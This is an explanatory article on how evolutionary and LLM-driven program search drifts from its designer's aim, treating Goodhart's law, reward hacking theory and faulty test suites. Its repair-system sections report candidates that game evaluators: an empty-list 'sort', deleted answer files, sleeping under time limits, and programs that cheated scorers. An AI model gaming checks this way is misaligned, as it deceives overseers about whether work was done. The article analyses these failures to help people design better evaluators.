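# Goal misspecification and drift in programs produced by evolutionary search

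## How evolutionary search produces programs

Evolutionary search is a way to produce software without writing it by hand. A computer generates many candidate programs, runs them, gives each a numerical score, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the ones that scored well. Experiments of this kind go back at least to the 1980s, and the field that grew out of them is called genetic programming. Since about 2023, some of the best-known systems have used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, to write the new candidates. This is called LLM-driven evolutionary search.

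The designer of an evolutionary search wants a program that does some job, but the search is guided only by a score that the designer hopes will track how well each program does it. Where the score does not, the winning program can score very well and still behave wrongly. This mismatch between the scoring rule and the designer's aim is called goal misspecification. A related problem, goal drift, develops over the generations of a run. Both problems arise from the way the search normally works.

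### The loop

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) gives the classical evolutionary loop in seven lines of pseudocode, and later systems keep its general structure.

Evolutionary search starts from an initial population of programs. The designer lists the building blocks that programs may contain. For arithmetic, these might be the four basic operations, the variable x and some constants. The software then assembles programs from these blocks at random, up to a maximum size. Nearly all of them are useless, but some come closer to working than others, which is enough to start the search. Poli and colleagues recommend a population of at least 500 as a rule. A designer who already has a passable program can fill the population with copies of it instead of random programs.

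Next the software runs every program, usually on several inputs called fitness cases, and compares the outputs with the desired ones. A rule called the fitness function turns this comparison into a number, such as an error, a running time or a payoff in a game. Running the programs takes most of the computing time. The total work is roughly the number of generations times the population size, the average program size and the number of fitness cases, so a run of 50 generations with 1,000 programs of 50 elements each on 20 inputs takes about 50 million elementary steps.

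Selection then determines which programs become parents. In tournament selection, the most common method in genetic programming, the software draws a few programs at random and makes the best of them a parent. Only rank within the tournament matters, so a program that is a hundred times better than its rivals wins no more often than one that is slightly better. This keeps a single early success from filling the next generation with its offspring. Truncation selection is a cruder method in which the software sorts the whole population, keeps the top fraction (such as the best fifth) and discards the rest. It therefore eliminates average programs, which can still win a tournament if the other programs drawn are worse.

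The software makes new programs from the parents, a step known as variation. Crossover replaces a piece of a copy of one parent with a piece of the other. Mutation changes a single parent, typically by replacing a piece of it with randomly generated code. Traditionally, crossover produces about 90% of the children, mutation produces about 1%, and the rest are plain copies, though Poli and colleagues add that an even mix of crossover and mutation also works well.

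The children replace the old generation and the loop repeats. In the simplest version, a program survives only if the software happens to copy it. Even the best program can disappear from the population, so the software keeps a separate record of the best one so far. Other systems keep an archive of earlier candidate programs and can select parents of any age from it.

The run stops at a generation limit, usually between ten and fifty, or earlier if a program meets a success criterion, such as an error below 0.1. It then outputs the best program found. The fitness score therefore determines which programs reproduce, whether the run stops early and which program the designer receives.

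### How the search stores a program

John Koza, whose 1992 book shaped the field, represented programs as expression trees. In the tree for x·x + x, the root is a plus sign with two branches: a multiplication with two x's below it, and a single x. Crossover swaps branches between two trees, and mutation replaces a branch with a new, randomly generated one.

For this to work, any branch has to make sense in any position, a property Koza named closure. Ordinary division lacks this property because an evolved expression may divide by zero. The usual fix is "protected" division, which returns a default value, typically 1, when the divisor is 0.

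Instead of a tree, a program can be a list of instructions that act on numbered memory slots: put x·x in slot 1, then add x to slot 1. It can also be a list for a stack machine, which takes its operands from the top of a pile of values and puts its results back there: push x, push x, multiply, push x, add. Both lists compute x·x + x, but they differ in which changes are small. If the last instruction is deleted, the slot version is still a complete program for x·x, while the stack version leaves two separate values on the pile.

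Evolutionary search was for a long time poorly suited to ordinary source code, because a random cut through a page of Python almost always produces something that does not run. Poli and colleagues note that genetic programming usually evolves expressions in a small, purpose-built language instead of the general languages programmers use. Language models removed most of this obstacle because their edits to source code usually produce valid code.

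### A worked example

Suppose the designer wants a program that computes x² + x, and scores candidates by their total error at x = 0, 1 and 2. The right outputs there are 0, 2 and 6. Selection has picked two parents, x·x + 1 and x + 2x. Crossover picks the 1 in the first and the lone x in the second and swaps them. (Most implementations keep just one child of each crossover; here both are on show.)

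| Program | Outputs at x = 0, 1, 2 | Total error | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: x² + x | 0, 2, 6 | – | 12 |
| Parent: x·x + 1 | 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Parent: x + 2x | 0, 3, 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Child: x·x + x | 0, 2, 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Child: 1 + 2x | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Rival: x² + x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) | 0, 2, 6 | 0 | 18 |

One child is perfect and the other is worse than both parents. Crossover produced both through a random swap, and the search ranks them by score only afterwards.

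The last row of the table shows the problem. The extra term x(x − 1)(x − 2) is zero at the three fitness cases, x = 0, 1 and 2, so the rival has the same error as the program the designer wanted, but at x = 3 it gives 18 where the right answer is 12. Multiplying the extra term by any constant keeps the error at zero, so there are infinitely many such rivals. Running the search for longer cannot help, because no program can have an error below zero. Adding x = 3 to the fitness cases rules out this rival, but another, with the extra term x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), still has zero error and gives 44 at x = 4, where the right answer is 20.

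In practice a search would probably find x·x + x first because it is easier to reach, not because of its score. Its tree has five elements, while the rival written out in full has fifteen.

### When a language model writes the variants

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, uses a language model for the variation step. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to problems including the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The task is to choose as many points as possible from an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, so that no three chosen points lie on a line.

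The user supplies a short file. One function, `evaluate`, checks that a set of points obeys the rule and returns its size, or nothing if the set breaks the rule. Another, `solve`, builds a set greedily by adding permitted points in order of priority. A third, `priority`, assigns those priorities and initially returns 0.0 for every point. The search evolves only `priority` and keeps the rest of the file as a fixed skeleton.

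Each round begins with two earlier versions of `priority` from the program database (the archive). The prompt lists the worse one first, as `priority_v0`, then the better one, as `priority_v1`, and ends with the header of `priority_v2`, whose body the model writes. The software runs the result, discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, and otherwise stores it with its score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from an off-the-shelf coding model without retraining it for the task.

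In genetic programming terms, the model performs both crossover and mutation, because it is given two parent programs and writes a new one related to both. Unlike classical mutation, which is random and needs operations designed for each kind of problem, the model draws on its familiarity with human-written code. The FunSearch team regarded the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and credited the results to its combination with the evaluator and the evolutionary loop.

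The Methods section of *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes how the system chooses parent programs. The program database is divided into subpopulations called islands. Every four hours, the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the top program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs whose scores match on every input. It picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a temperature. Lowering T makes the system favour high-scoring groups more strongly. Within the chosen group, it favours shorter programs.

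In the x² + x example, the right program and its rival score the same on every input, so they would be in the same group, and the preference for shorter programs would make the shorter one a parent more often. That program is the right one here, but if the designer had wanted the fifteen-element expression, the same rule would have pushed the search towards the wrong program.

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs reached that size. FunSearch also evolved rules for bin packing, the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few containers as possible as they arrive. The search scored candidates on generated problems of one size, and the resulting rule was then tested on standard benchmark problems that had played no part in the scoring (a held-out test). On the smallest of these, the evolved rule used 5.30%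 more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for the usual "best fit" rule. On the largest, it used 2.47% more, against 4.94%. The evolved rule's advantage was larger on problems bigger than any used in the search, so a program selected for its score does not always fall short of the intended aim.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor system, evolves whole files rather than a single function. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that the user marks each editable section of a program with a pair of comment lines and writes an `evaluate` function that returns one or more scores. The prompt contains the current program, several earlier programs with their scores, instructions, and optional background such as equations or papers. The model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. The software applies the edits to the current program,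 runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program in the database.

FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves hundreds of lines in any language, and a single evaluation can take hours. It needs thousands of model samples, while FunSearch needed millions. It can run quick tests first and reserve longer ones for candidates that pass. It can also have a separate language model grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity, and the search then rewards those grades alongside the other scores.

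*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions islands or MAP-Elites for the program database. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best in each range of program length, so that one successful design does not crowd out the rest. Only correct programs that rank near the top go back into the database.

Outside Google, people run the same loop with open-source systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. OpenEvolve has the same parts as AlphaEvolve, and researchers often use it as a reference system in experiments. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with islands, an archive and a population of 40, alongside two other strategies.

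To measure how much evolution contributes, Oved and colleagues compared it with repeatedly asking the model for a fresh program, with no parents in the prompt, and keeping the best. A fresh sample is cheaper, by a factor of nearly six on average, because its prompt contains no earlier programs. They gave both approaches the same number of tokens (the units of text that users of a model pay for) and removed programs that had cheated the scorer. Evolution then led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and strategy. In the other three it led by 23 to 28%, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. These margins are lower bounds, because the evolved programs were still improving when the comparison ended, while the independent samples had mostly levelled off. On many tasks, most of the gain seems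 to come from picking the best of many samples, which is still selection on the score but without inheritance.

By 2026, evolutionary search is used for both infrastructure and mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) listed an evolved scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, a simplified circuit for an AI chip, and a 23% speed-up of a core operation in training Gemini models. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. Other engineers have adapted it to homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. Oved and colleagues' tasks include scheduling for language-model servers and transactions, and planning data broadcasts between cloud sites.

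### The aim, the rule, the software and the result

Every one of these searches involves four things that are easily confused. The intended objective is what the designer wants the program to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The fitness function is the rule that assigns the score. The evaluator is the software that applies the rule, including any tests, simulators and measuring code. The fourth is how the winning program behaves once it is in use.

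In the worked example, the intended objective is x² + x for every x, but the fitness function is the total error at three inputs. The gap between objective and fitness function is smaller in the textbook run in Poli and colleagues, who want an expression that matches x² + x + 1 everywhere between −1 and 1. The natural measure is the area between the two curves, but computing it exactly is often impractical, so they add up the errors at 21 evenly spaced points. The cap set problem has hardly any gap, because the mathematicians wanted a large valid set and the score is the size of the set after an exact check of its validity.

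The evaluator can also depart from the fitness function. If the code that adds up the errors skips any input on which the candidate crashes, a program that crashes on all three inputs has a total error of zero and counts as a perfect solution, even though the fitness function as written never called for crashing. A program can also depend on a peculiarity of the evaluator that isn't a bug. With protected division, x divided by x equals 1 even at x = 0, and Poli and colleagues point out that this gives the search a convenient way to build the constant 1. The same expression fails at zero in an ordinary programming language.

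*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction in sorting 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from evolutionary experiments. One category covers misspecified fitness functions, which rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended. Another covers programs and simulated creatures that took advantage of bugs in software or hardware. Both produce exploits, which score well without achieving the intended objective, but a misspecified fitness function has to be rethought, while a bug can be fixed without changing the function.

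In an LLM-driven system, describing the objective in words does not close the gap between what the customer wants and what the evaluator measures. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the customer's problem description, of up to 5,000 characters, goes into the prompt, and the scores come separately from the evaluator. The description therefore influences which variants the model writes, but their survival depends on the scores. A program that ignores the description and scores well will be used to produce new variants, unless the customer has the evaluator check that programs follow the description. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* makes the customer responsible for the evaluator, while Google provides the models, the program database and the component that assembles prompts.

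Designers do not always know their full objective at the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, describes subject experts who worked hard over many months to find the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead the system to valid solutions. They discovered some of their requirements only when a run violated them.

Goal misspecification is a mismatch between the fitness function and the intended objective. It can be present from the first generation without doing harm, as when the search for x² + x happens to stop at x·x + x. The same mismatch can occur in real code during automated program repair, which evolves patches for faulty software until the software passes its tests.

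Goal drift occurs when, over generations, what the evolved programs do or what they are selected for moves away from the intended objective. It can happen even if the fitness function never changes. Early in the worked example, a lower error at 0, 1 and 2 generally means a better approximation of x² + x, so selecting for a lower error also selects for better approximations. Once the error reaches zero, the score no longer tracks the quality of the approximation. If the run continues, a lineage (a chain of ancestors and descendants) can pass from x·x + x to its rival with no change in score, while the error at x = 3 goes from 0 to 6. What the programs are selected for can also change, for example when someone alters the tests halfway through, or when the programs are agents that rewrite their own code, including the code that produces their successors.

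Genetic drift, a term from biology, is random change in a population that selection does not cause, and it is distinct from goal drift. In a population of ten programs with zero error, seven might be copies of x·x + x and three copies of the rival. If the search picks parents at random, the next generation may have six copies of x·x + x and four of the rival, or nine and one. If nothing new arises, one form eventually takes over by luck alone, and the rival has a three in ten chance of being that form. If the rival takes over, genetic drift has caused goal drift. But each can happen without the other. A population that changes by chance from x·x + x to x + x·x has undergone genetic drift and still computes exactly what the designer wanted. Strong selection on a badly chosen score can move programs away from the aim with hardly any luck involved.

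## Why selecting for a score departs from the designer's aim

An exact formula from evolutionary biology shows how much one generation of selecting programs by score also improves them by the designer's own standard.

### The Price equation

Give every program in a population two numbers. One is its true quality z, meaning how well it achieves the intended objective, whether or not anyone can measure that. The other is w, its number of offspring in the next generation. The change in average quality from one generation to the next is then

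Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

A bar and E both denote an average over the population. The Δz on the right is the average z of a program's offspring minus the program's own z. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when better programs tend to have more offspring.

George Price, for whom the equation is named, started from changes in the frequency of a gene. But *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) already presented this as one application of a treatment of "selection in general", and the derivation doesn't depend on genes. A program's w offspring have an average quality of z + Δz, so the average over all offspring is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting z̄ and substituting Cov(w, z) + w̄z̄ for E(wz) gives the equation. The variable z can also stand for other properties, such as program length, in which case the equation describes bloat, the growth of programs without a matching gain in score.

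Here is a population of four programs that leaves four offspring.

| Program | True quality z | Offspring w | Quality of the offspring | Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 7 and 7 | −1 |

Average quality starts at 5, and w̄ is 1. The average of w times z is (0 + 4 + 6 + 16)/4 = 6.5, so the covariance is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5. This is the selection term, the amount average quality would have risen with perfect copying. But variation lowered average quality by 1, since the average of wΔz is (0 − 2 − 2)/4 = −1. The net gain is 0.5, which matches the offspring's average of 5.5.

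Now suppose program A exploits a bug in the evaluator, so that A gets the two offspring and D gets none. The average of w times z drops to (4 + 4 + 6 + 0)/4 = 3.5, and the covariance is −1.5. Even if every child is a perfect copy of its parent, average quality falls from 5 to 3.5 in one generation. The search worked correctly, and the average score has probably gone up.

The score affects the equation only through w, by determining which programs reproduce. Harris (2026) shows in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that when z is reproductive success itself, the selection term is the variance of w divided by its mean, which can never be negative. So selection always favours reproductive success, but it favours true quality only to the extent that quality and number of offspring are correlated in the current population. The variation term is not guaranteed to favour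 either, and Harris notes that when mutation is appreciable, even average reproductive success need not rise.

The covariance describes only the current population, so it has to be recalculated in every generation. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out that the equation in its most abstract form does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. In the search for x² + x, the covariance starts positive and drops to about zero once every program has a perfect score on the three fitness cases.

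Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, applied Price's equation to genetic algorithms, which are closely related to genetic programming but usually evolve strings instead of programs. John Holland's schema theorem was the standard explanation of why these algorithms work, but Altenberg argued that it has no implications for how well an algorithm performs. Explanations based on the theorem depended on an unstated assumption that fit parents have fit offspring, which Price's equation makes explicit. Langdon and Poli's *Foundations of Genetic Programming* gives an overview of the main theorems in the wider theory of evolving programs.

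### How much of a winning score is luck

A score that is right on average still tends to overestimate the winner. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Because they have the same distribution, each accounts for half of a candidate's score on average. A program that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2. On average, half of the winner's apparent gain is therefore error, however many candidates there are.

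The highest of n standard normal draws has an average, m, of about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.80 for 8,000. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the best score averages √2 × m. The expected true value of the program with that score is half as much, or m/√2. For 100 candidates, this gives a score of 3.5 and a true value of 1.8.

So far, more candidates mean a better winner. We now add a rare exploit by giving each candidate a 0.001 probability of being a program with a true value of 0 and a score above all the others. If any such program turns up, it wins. The chance that none turns up among n candidates is 0.999ⁿ, so the winner's expected true value is 0.999ⁿ × m/√2.

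| Candidates | Best ordinary score | Its true value | Chance of no exploit | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 99% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 90% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 37% | 0.8 |
| 8,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 0.001 |

The best point to stop the search is somewhere between 100 and 200 candidates, but the designer can't identify it from the top score, which keeps rising. By 8,000 candidates, the winner is about as good as a program picked at random, because its true value is about 0 and the average candidate's is 0.

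The calculation treats the candidates as independent draws, but they inherit code from earlier programs. Before an exploit appears, this could raise or lower the chance of finding one. Eight thousand programs descended from a few ancestors try fewer different ideas than 8,000 fresh ones, so they may miss the exploit. But if a popular parent is one edit away from it, its offspring are far more likely than one in a thousand to find it. The effect is clearer after the exploit appears, because selection multiplies the programs that use it. In the worst run that Oved and colleagues audited, the 69 top-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit.

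### Kinds of Goodhart effect

The popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits this into four mechanisms and mentions evolutionary selection as one form of pressure on a measure.

Regressional Goodhart is the half-luck effect just calculated. Their model also treats the metric as the goal plus normal noise, and they stress that no inexact metric can avoid the effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, rates it the easiest kind to overcome, because you can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount each score. Halving every score, as in the example, gives the designer a realistic estimate of the winner's true value but doesn't change which program wins. Discounting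 changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. A program that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5. One that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25, perhaps because the evaluator ran it on more cases, has an expected true value of 2.0 and should win.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the population into a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. One cause is a score that approximates the goal well for ordinary programs but poorly for unusual ones. Another is a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for. The rare exploit in the table is a change of regime, because higher scores are better up to a certain score and every program above it is an exploit. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because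 the change is sharp.

In experiments with language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used two methods to optimise answers for the score of a reward model, an AI model trained to grade them. One method was to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score, which amounts to a single generation of selection. As optimisation increased, true quality first rose and then fell, and the paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. In its example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep giving higher scores to longer answers past the point where length helps.

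Causal Goodhart requires an action that changes the metric or something that influences it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's clearest example, a teacher alters pupils' grades, which does nothing for their learning. A candidate program can do something similar if it can write to the file where the evaluator keeps its scores, but not if it can only return an answer. The comparison is slightly loose because Manheim and Garrabrant have the person using the metric take the action, whereas here the program does.

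Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. The usual example is the bounty on cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them. Random mutation has no goals, so the label fits classical genetic programming badly. It fits somewhat better when a language model that has been given a description of the scoring writes the variants. But the same mechanism can work without an adversary. The designer assumes that some cause is fixed, such as the number of cobras in captivity, when it can in fact change and raise the metric. Random mutation can also produce a program that raises its score by changing such a cause.

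### When the errors have heavy tails

The exploit in the table is a hand-chosen lump of probability. A smooth distribution of errors can have nearly the same effect, depending on its tail, meaning how quickly the probability of a very large error falls as the size of the error increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, that a distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

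The paper mainly concerns the training of language models on human feedback, but it also analyses an optimiser that accepts every candidate whose score passes a threshold, which is close to truncation selection. The score is the true value V plus an independent error X. If X has a heavy tail (strictly, a slightly stronger property called subexponentiality) and the tail of V is lighter by a sufficient margin, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted candidates returns to the average of the whole population, as if there had been no selection. If instead the tail of X falls off faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, their expected true value grows without limit, even though the score still contains error.

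When a program's true value and the error in its score both have light tails, a very high total most likely comes from both being fairly large. When the error has a heavy tail, a very high total most likely comes from an enormous error on an ordinary program, so the threshold selects programs for their error alone.

The designer partly decides which case applies by choosing the form of the score. If the score is the old running time divided by the new one, a program that skips the work takes almost no time, so its score has no practical ceiling. A pass rate on tests can't exceed 100%, so an exploit can tie with a correct program but never beat it. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophic case, but warn that a cap does harm of its own where true value is heavy-tailed. For example, rewarding a stock-trading program on capped profits gives it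 no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

The encouraging half of the result requires the error to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this condition seems to be violated in practice. In their example of what can then go wrong, true value is standard normal. Middling programs, those with a true value between −1 and 1, get a normal error with variance 4, and all others are scored perfectly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. About one candidate in a billion has a true value of at least 6, but about one in 800 is a middling program that scores at least 6 through error. Nearly all programs above a high threshold are therefore middling. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value approaches 0 as the threshold rises. This appears to be a mistake, since better middling programs need less error to pass, which raises the limit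 to 1. Their point still holds, because the expected true value never exceeds 1 however strict the threshold.

Dependence between a score's error and a candidate's quality can also make the score harmful rather than just useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when increasing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it damages the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs an example of the strong form in which the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors. As the score rises, the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the thickness of the tail doesn't reliably indicate danger once error and quality are linked.

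### A definition of reward hacking

A fitness function would be safe under any amount of search if a higher score never meant lower true quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) applies this standard to reinforcement learning, where a policy (a rule for choosing actions) takes the place of the program. J₁(π) and J₂(π) denote the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders, that is, if the set contains π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

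Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because no set of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

Their main theorem shows that if the set includes all policies, including random ones, an unhackable reward function either treats every policy alike or ranks them all exactly as the true one does. This is because a random policy can mix good and bad behaviour in any proportion, so even a slight difference between two rankings shows up in some mixture. For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable reward function that neither treats them all alike nor copies the true ranking,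 as long as the policies don't all behave identically.

The second theorem applies to any actual search, because a search visits finitely many programs, but it shows only that some unhackable function exists and gives no reason to think the designer is using it. The total error at x = 0, 1 and 2, for example, is hackable. It ranks the rival program, with an error of 0, above x² + x + 0.1, with an error of 0.3, although at x = 3 the rival is off by 6 and the other by 0.1. An unhackable function also permits ties, which can let a search lose quality. The robot rewarded for two rooms earns as much when it stops cleaning the kitchen, so selection does not preserve that behavior.

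The discouraging theorem also has limits. It applies to rewards that add up step by step in a finite environment, and the score of a whole program need not take that form. Skalse and colleagues also note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. One misordered pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, and the search may never find that pair. For this reason, they call their definition arguably too strict. A robot learning to wash dishes will not discover a policy that solves climate change, but the definition would still take such a policy into account.

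*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, hacking is possible if the policy that maximises a reasonable proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This suits evolutionary search, which often starts from a working program that can serve as the reference. However, whether a result counts as hacking then depends on the starting point. In the rare-exploit example, a winner with a true value of 0 counts as hacking if the designer began with a program worth 1. It does not count if the designer began with random programs worth 0 on average, because the winner is no worse than they were.

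### Whether more search always makes matters worse

Selecting for a score does not always depart from the designer's aim. If scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, and no candidate exploits the evaluator, the winner's true value rises from 1.1 to 2.7 as the search grows from 10 candidates to 8,000. If the evaluator is exact, as with the size of a valid cap set, the score and the objective are the same. Results with flawed scores are mixed. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect rewards for a range of environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

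Majka and El-Mhamdi let goal and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and select every candidate with a score above m. For large m, the expected value of the goal is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), or m/2 when a = b = 1 and c = 0. As m grows, this expected value rises without limit, but the correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates falls towards zero, roughly as √2/m in the same example. They call this benign Goodhart. A designer who finds that score hardly predicts quality among the top programs in the archive therefore can't conclude that the search has stopped helping, because score may still have been a good guide to which programs belonged in that group.

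A correlated score stays useful, then, when large errors become rare faster than large differences in true quality, when large errors aren't concentrated in bad programs, and when exploits are rare for the size of the search. The last condition is the easiest to quantify. Nobody knows in advance the probability p that a candidate is an exploit, but exploits start to cause trouble well before the search reaches 1/p candidates. Reducing p from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 raises the true quality of the winner among 8,000 candidates from nearly zero to about 2.5.

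Designers can also use computing time to measure candidates more accurately instead of scoring more of them. Suppose the error in the normal example is pure noise, such as variation in timing, and is independent on each run of the evaluator. Scoring 400 candidates once each gives a winner with an expected true value of about 2.1. Scoring 100 candidates four times each and averaging takes the same number of runs, but it cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the winner's expected true value to about 2.2. Averaging helps only with noise, because a program that passes a fixed set of tests for the wrong reason will pass them again on every run, and its offspring may inherit the flaw.

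## Programs that pass the tests and fail the task

An evaluator can work exactly as written and still pass a wrong program, because its tests cover too little of the intended objective. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from automated program repair, which searches for a patch (a change to the code) that makes a faulty program pass its tests. Researchers call a patch plausible if the patched program passes every test used in the search. They call it correct only if it removes the fault and preserves the rest of the program's intended behaviour. The search stops at a plausible patch, whether or not that patch is correct.

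### How GenProg searches for a patch

GenProg, the best-known repair system built on genetic programming, takes a program's source code and a test suite with at least one failing test. The failing tests expose the fault, and the passing tests represent behaviour the patch must preserve. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes the steps that follow.

To locate the fault, GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. It then edits statements that failing tests execute, favoring those that no passing test executes.

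GenProg creates each candidate program by editing the original. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaces a statement with such a copy. GenProg never writes a new statement, so it relies on programs being repetitive enough that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another.

GenProg's fitness function is a weighted count of the tests that the edited program passes. The search applies selection, crossover and mutation to the sets of edits until a candidate passes every test or time runs out.

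A successful candidate often contains edits that contribute nothing to its score, which is a form of bloat. GenProg therefore minimises the patch by discarding edits that the program doesn't need to pass the tests. This also removes edits that matter only for untested behaviour.

### The sorting program that returned an empty list

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. According to Lehman and colleagues, the tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the patch got a perfect score. In other GenProg runs, candidate programs deleted the files containing the correct answers or slept to stay under a limit on processor time.

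The missing test is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. In Python, the complete check looks like this:

```
from collections import Counter

def passes(program, numbers):
    original = list(numbers)
    result = program(numbers)
    in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    same_numbers = Counter(result) == Counter(original)
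    return in_order and same_numbers
```

A designer in a hurry might have checked only that the output has the right length. For the input 3, 1, 2, the difference is easy to see:

| Output | In order | Right length | Same numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 3, 1, 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The copy in the first line of the function also matters. Without it, a program could empty the input list and return that same list, and the check would compare two empty lists.

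The complete check accepts only the right answer for each tested input, but a program can pass it and still fail to sort other inputs. Tests can therefore fall short by checking too little about each output or by using too few inputs.

Lehman and colleagues add that in all their GenProg cases, changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs. Improving the tests was less successful on larger programs.

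### The C patches and Kali

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in C programs such as the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. RSRepair, a related system that makes random single edits without evolution, reportedly repaired all 24 defects it attempted, and AE, another related system that searches in a fixed order, repaired 54 of the 105.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the patches by applying each one, recompiling the program, running it on the test inputs and comparing its output with the correct output. They then examined every plausible patch by hand and wrote a new test to expose the fault in each wrong one, unless an existing test already did. For RSRepair, they considered only the first five patches per defect.

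| System | Patches checked | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported patches were not even plausible. The evaluator accepted them because the testing code was faulty. Scripts for libtiff, for example, checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error.

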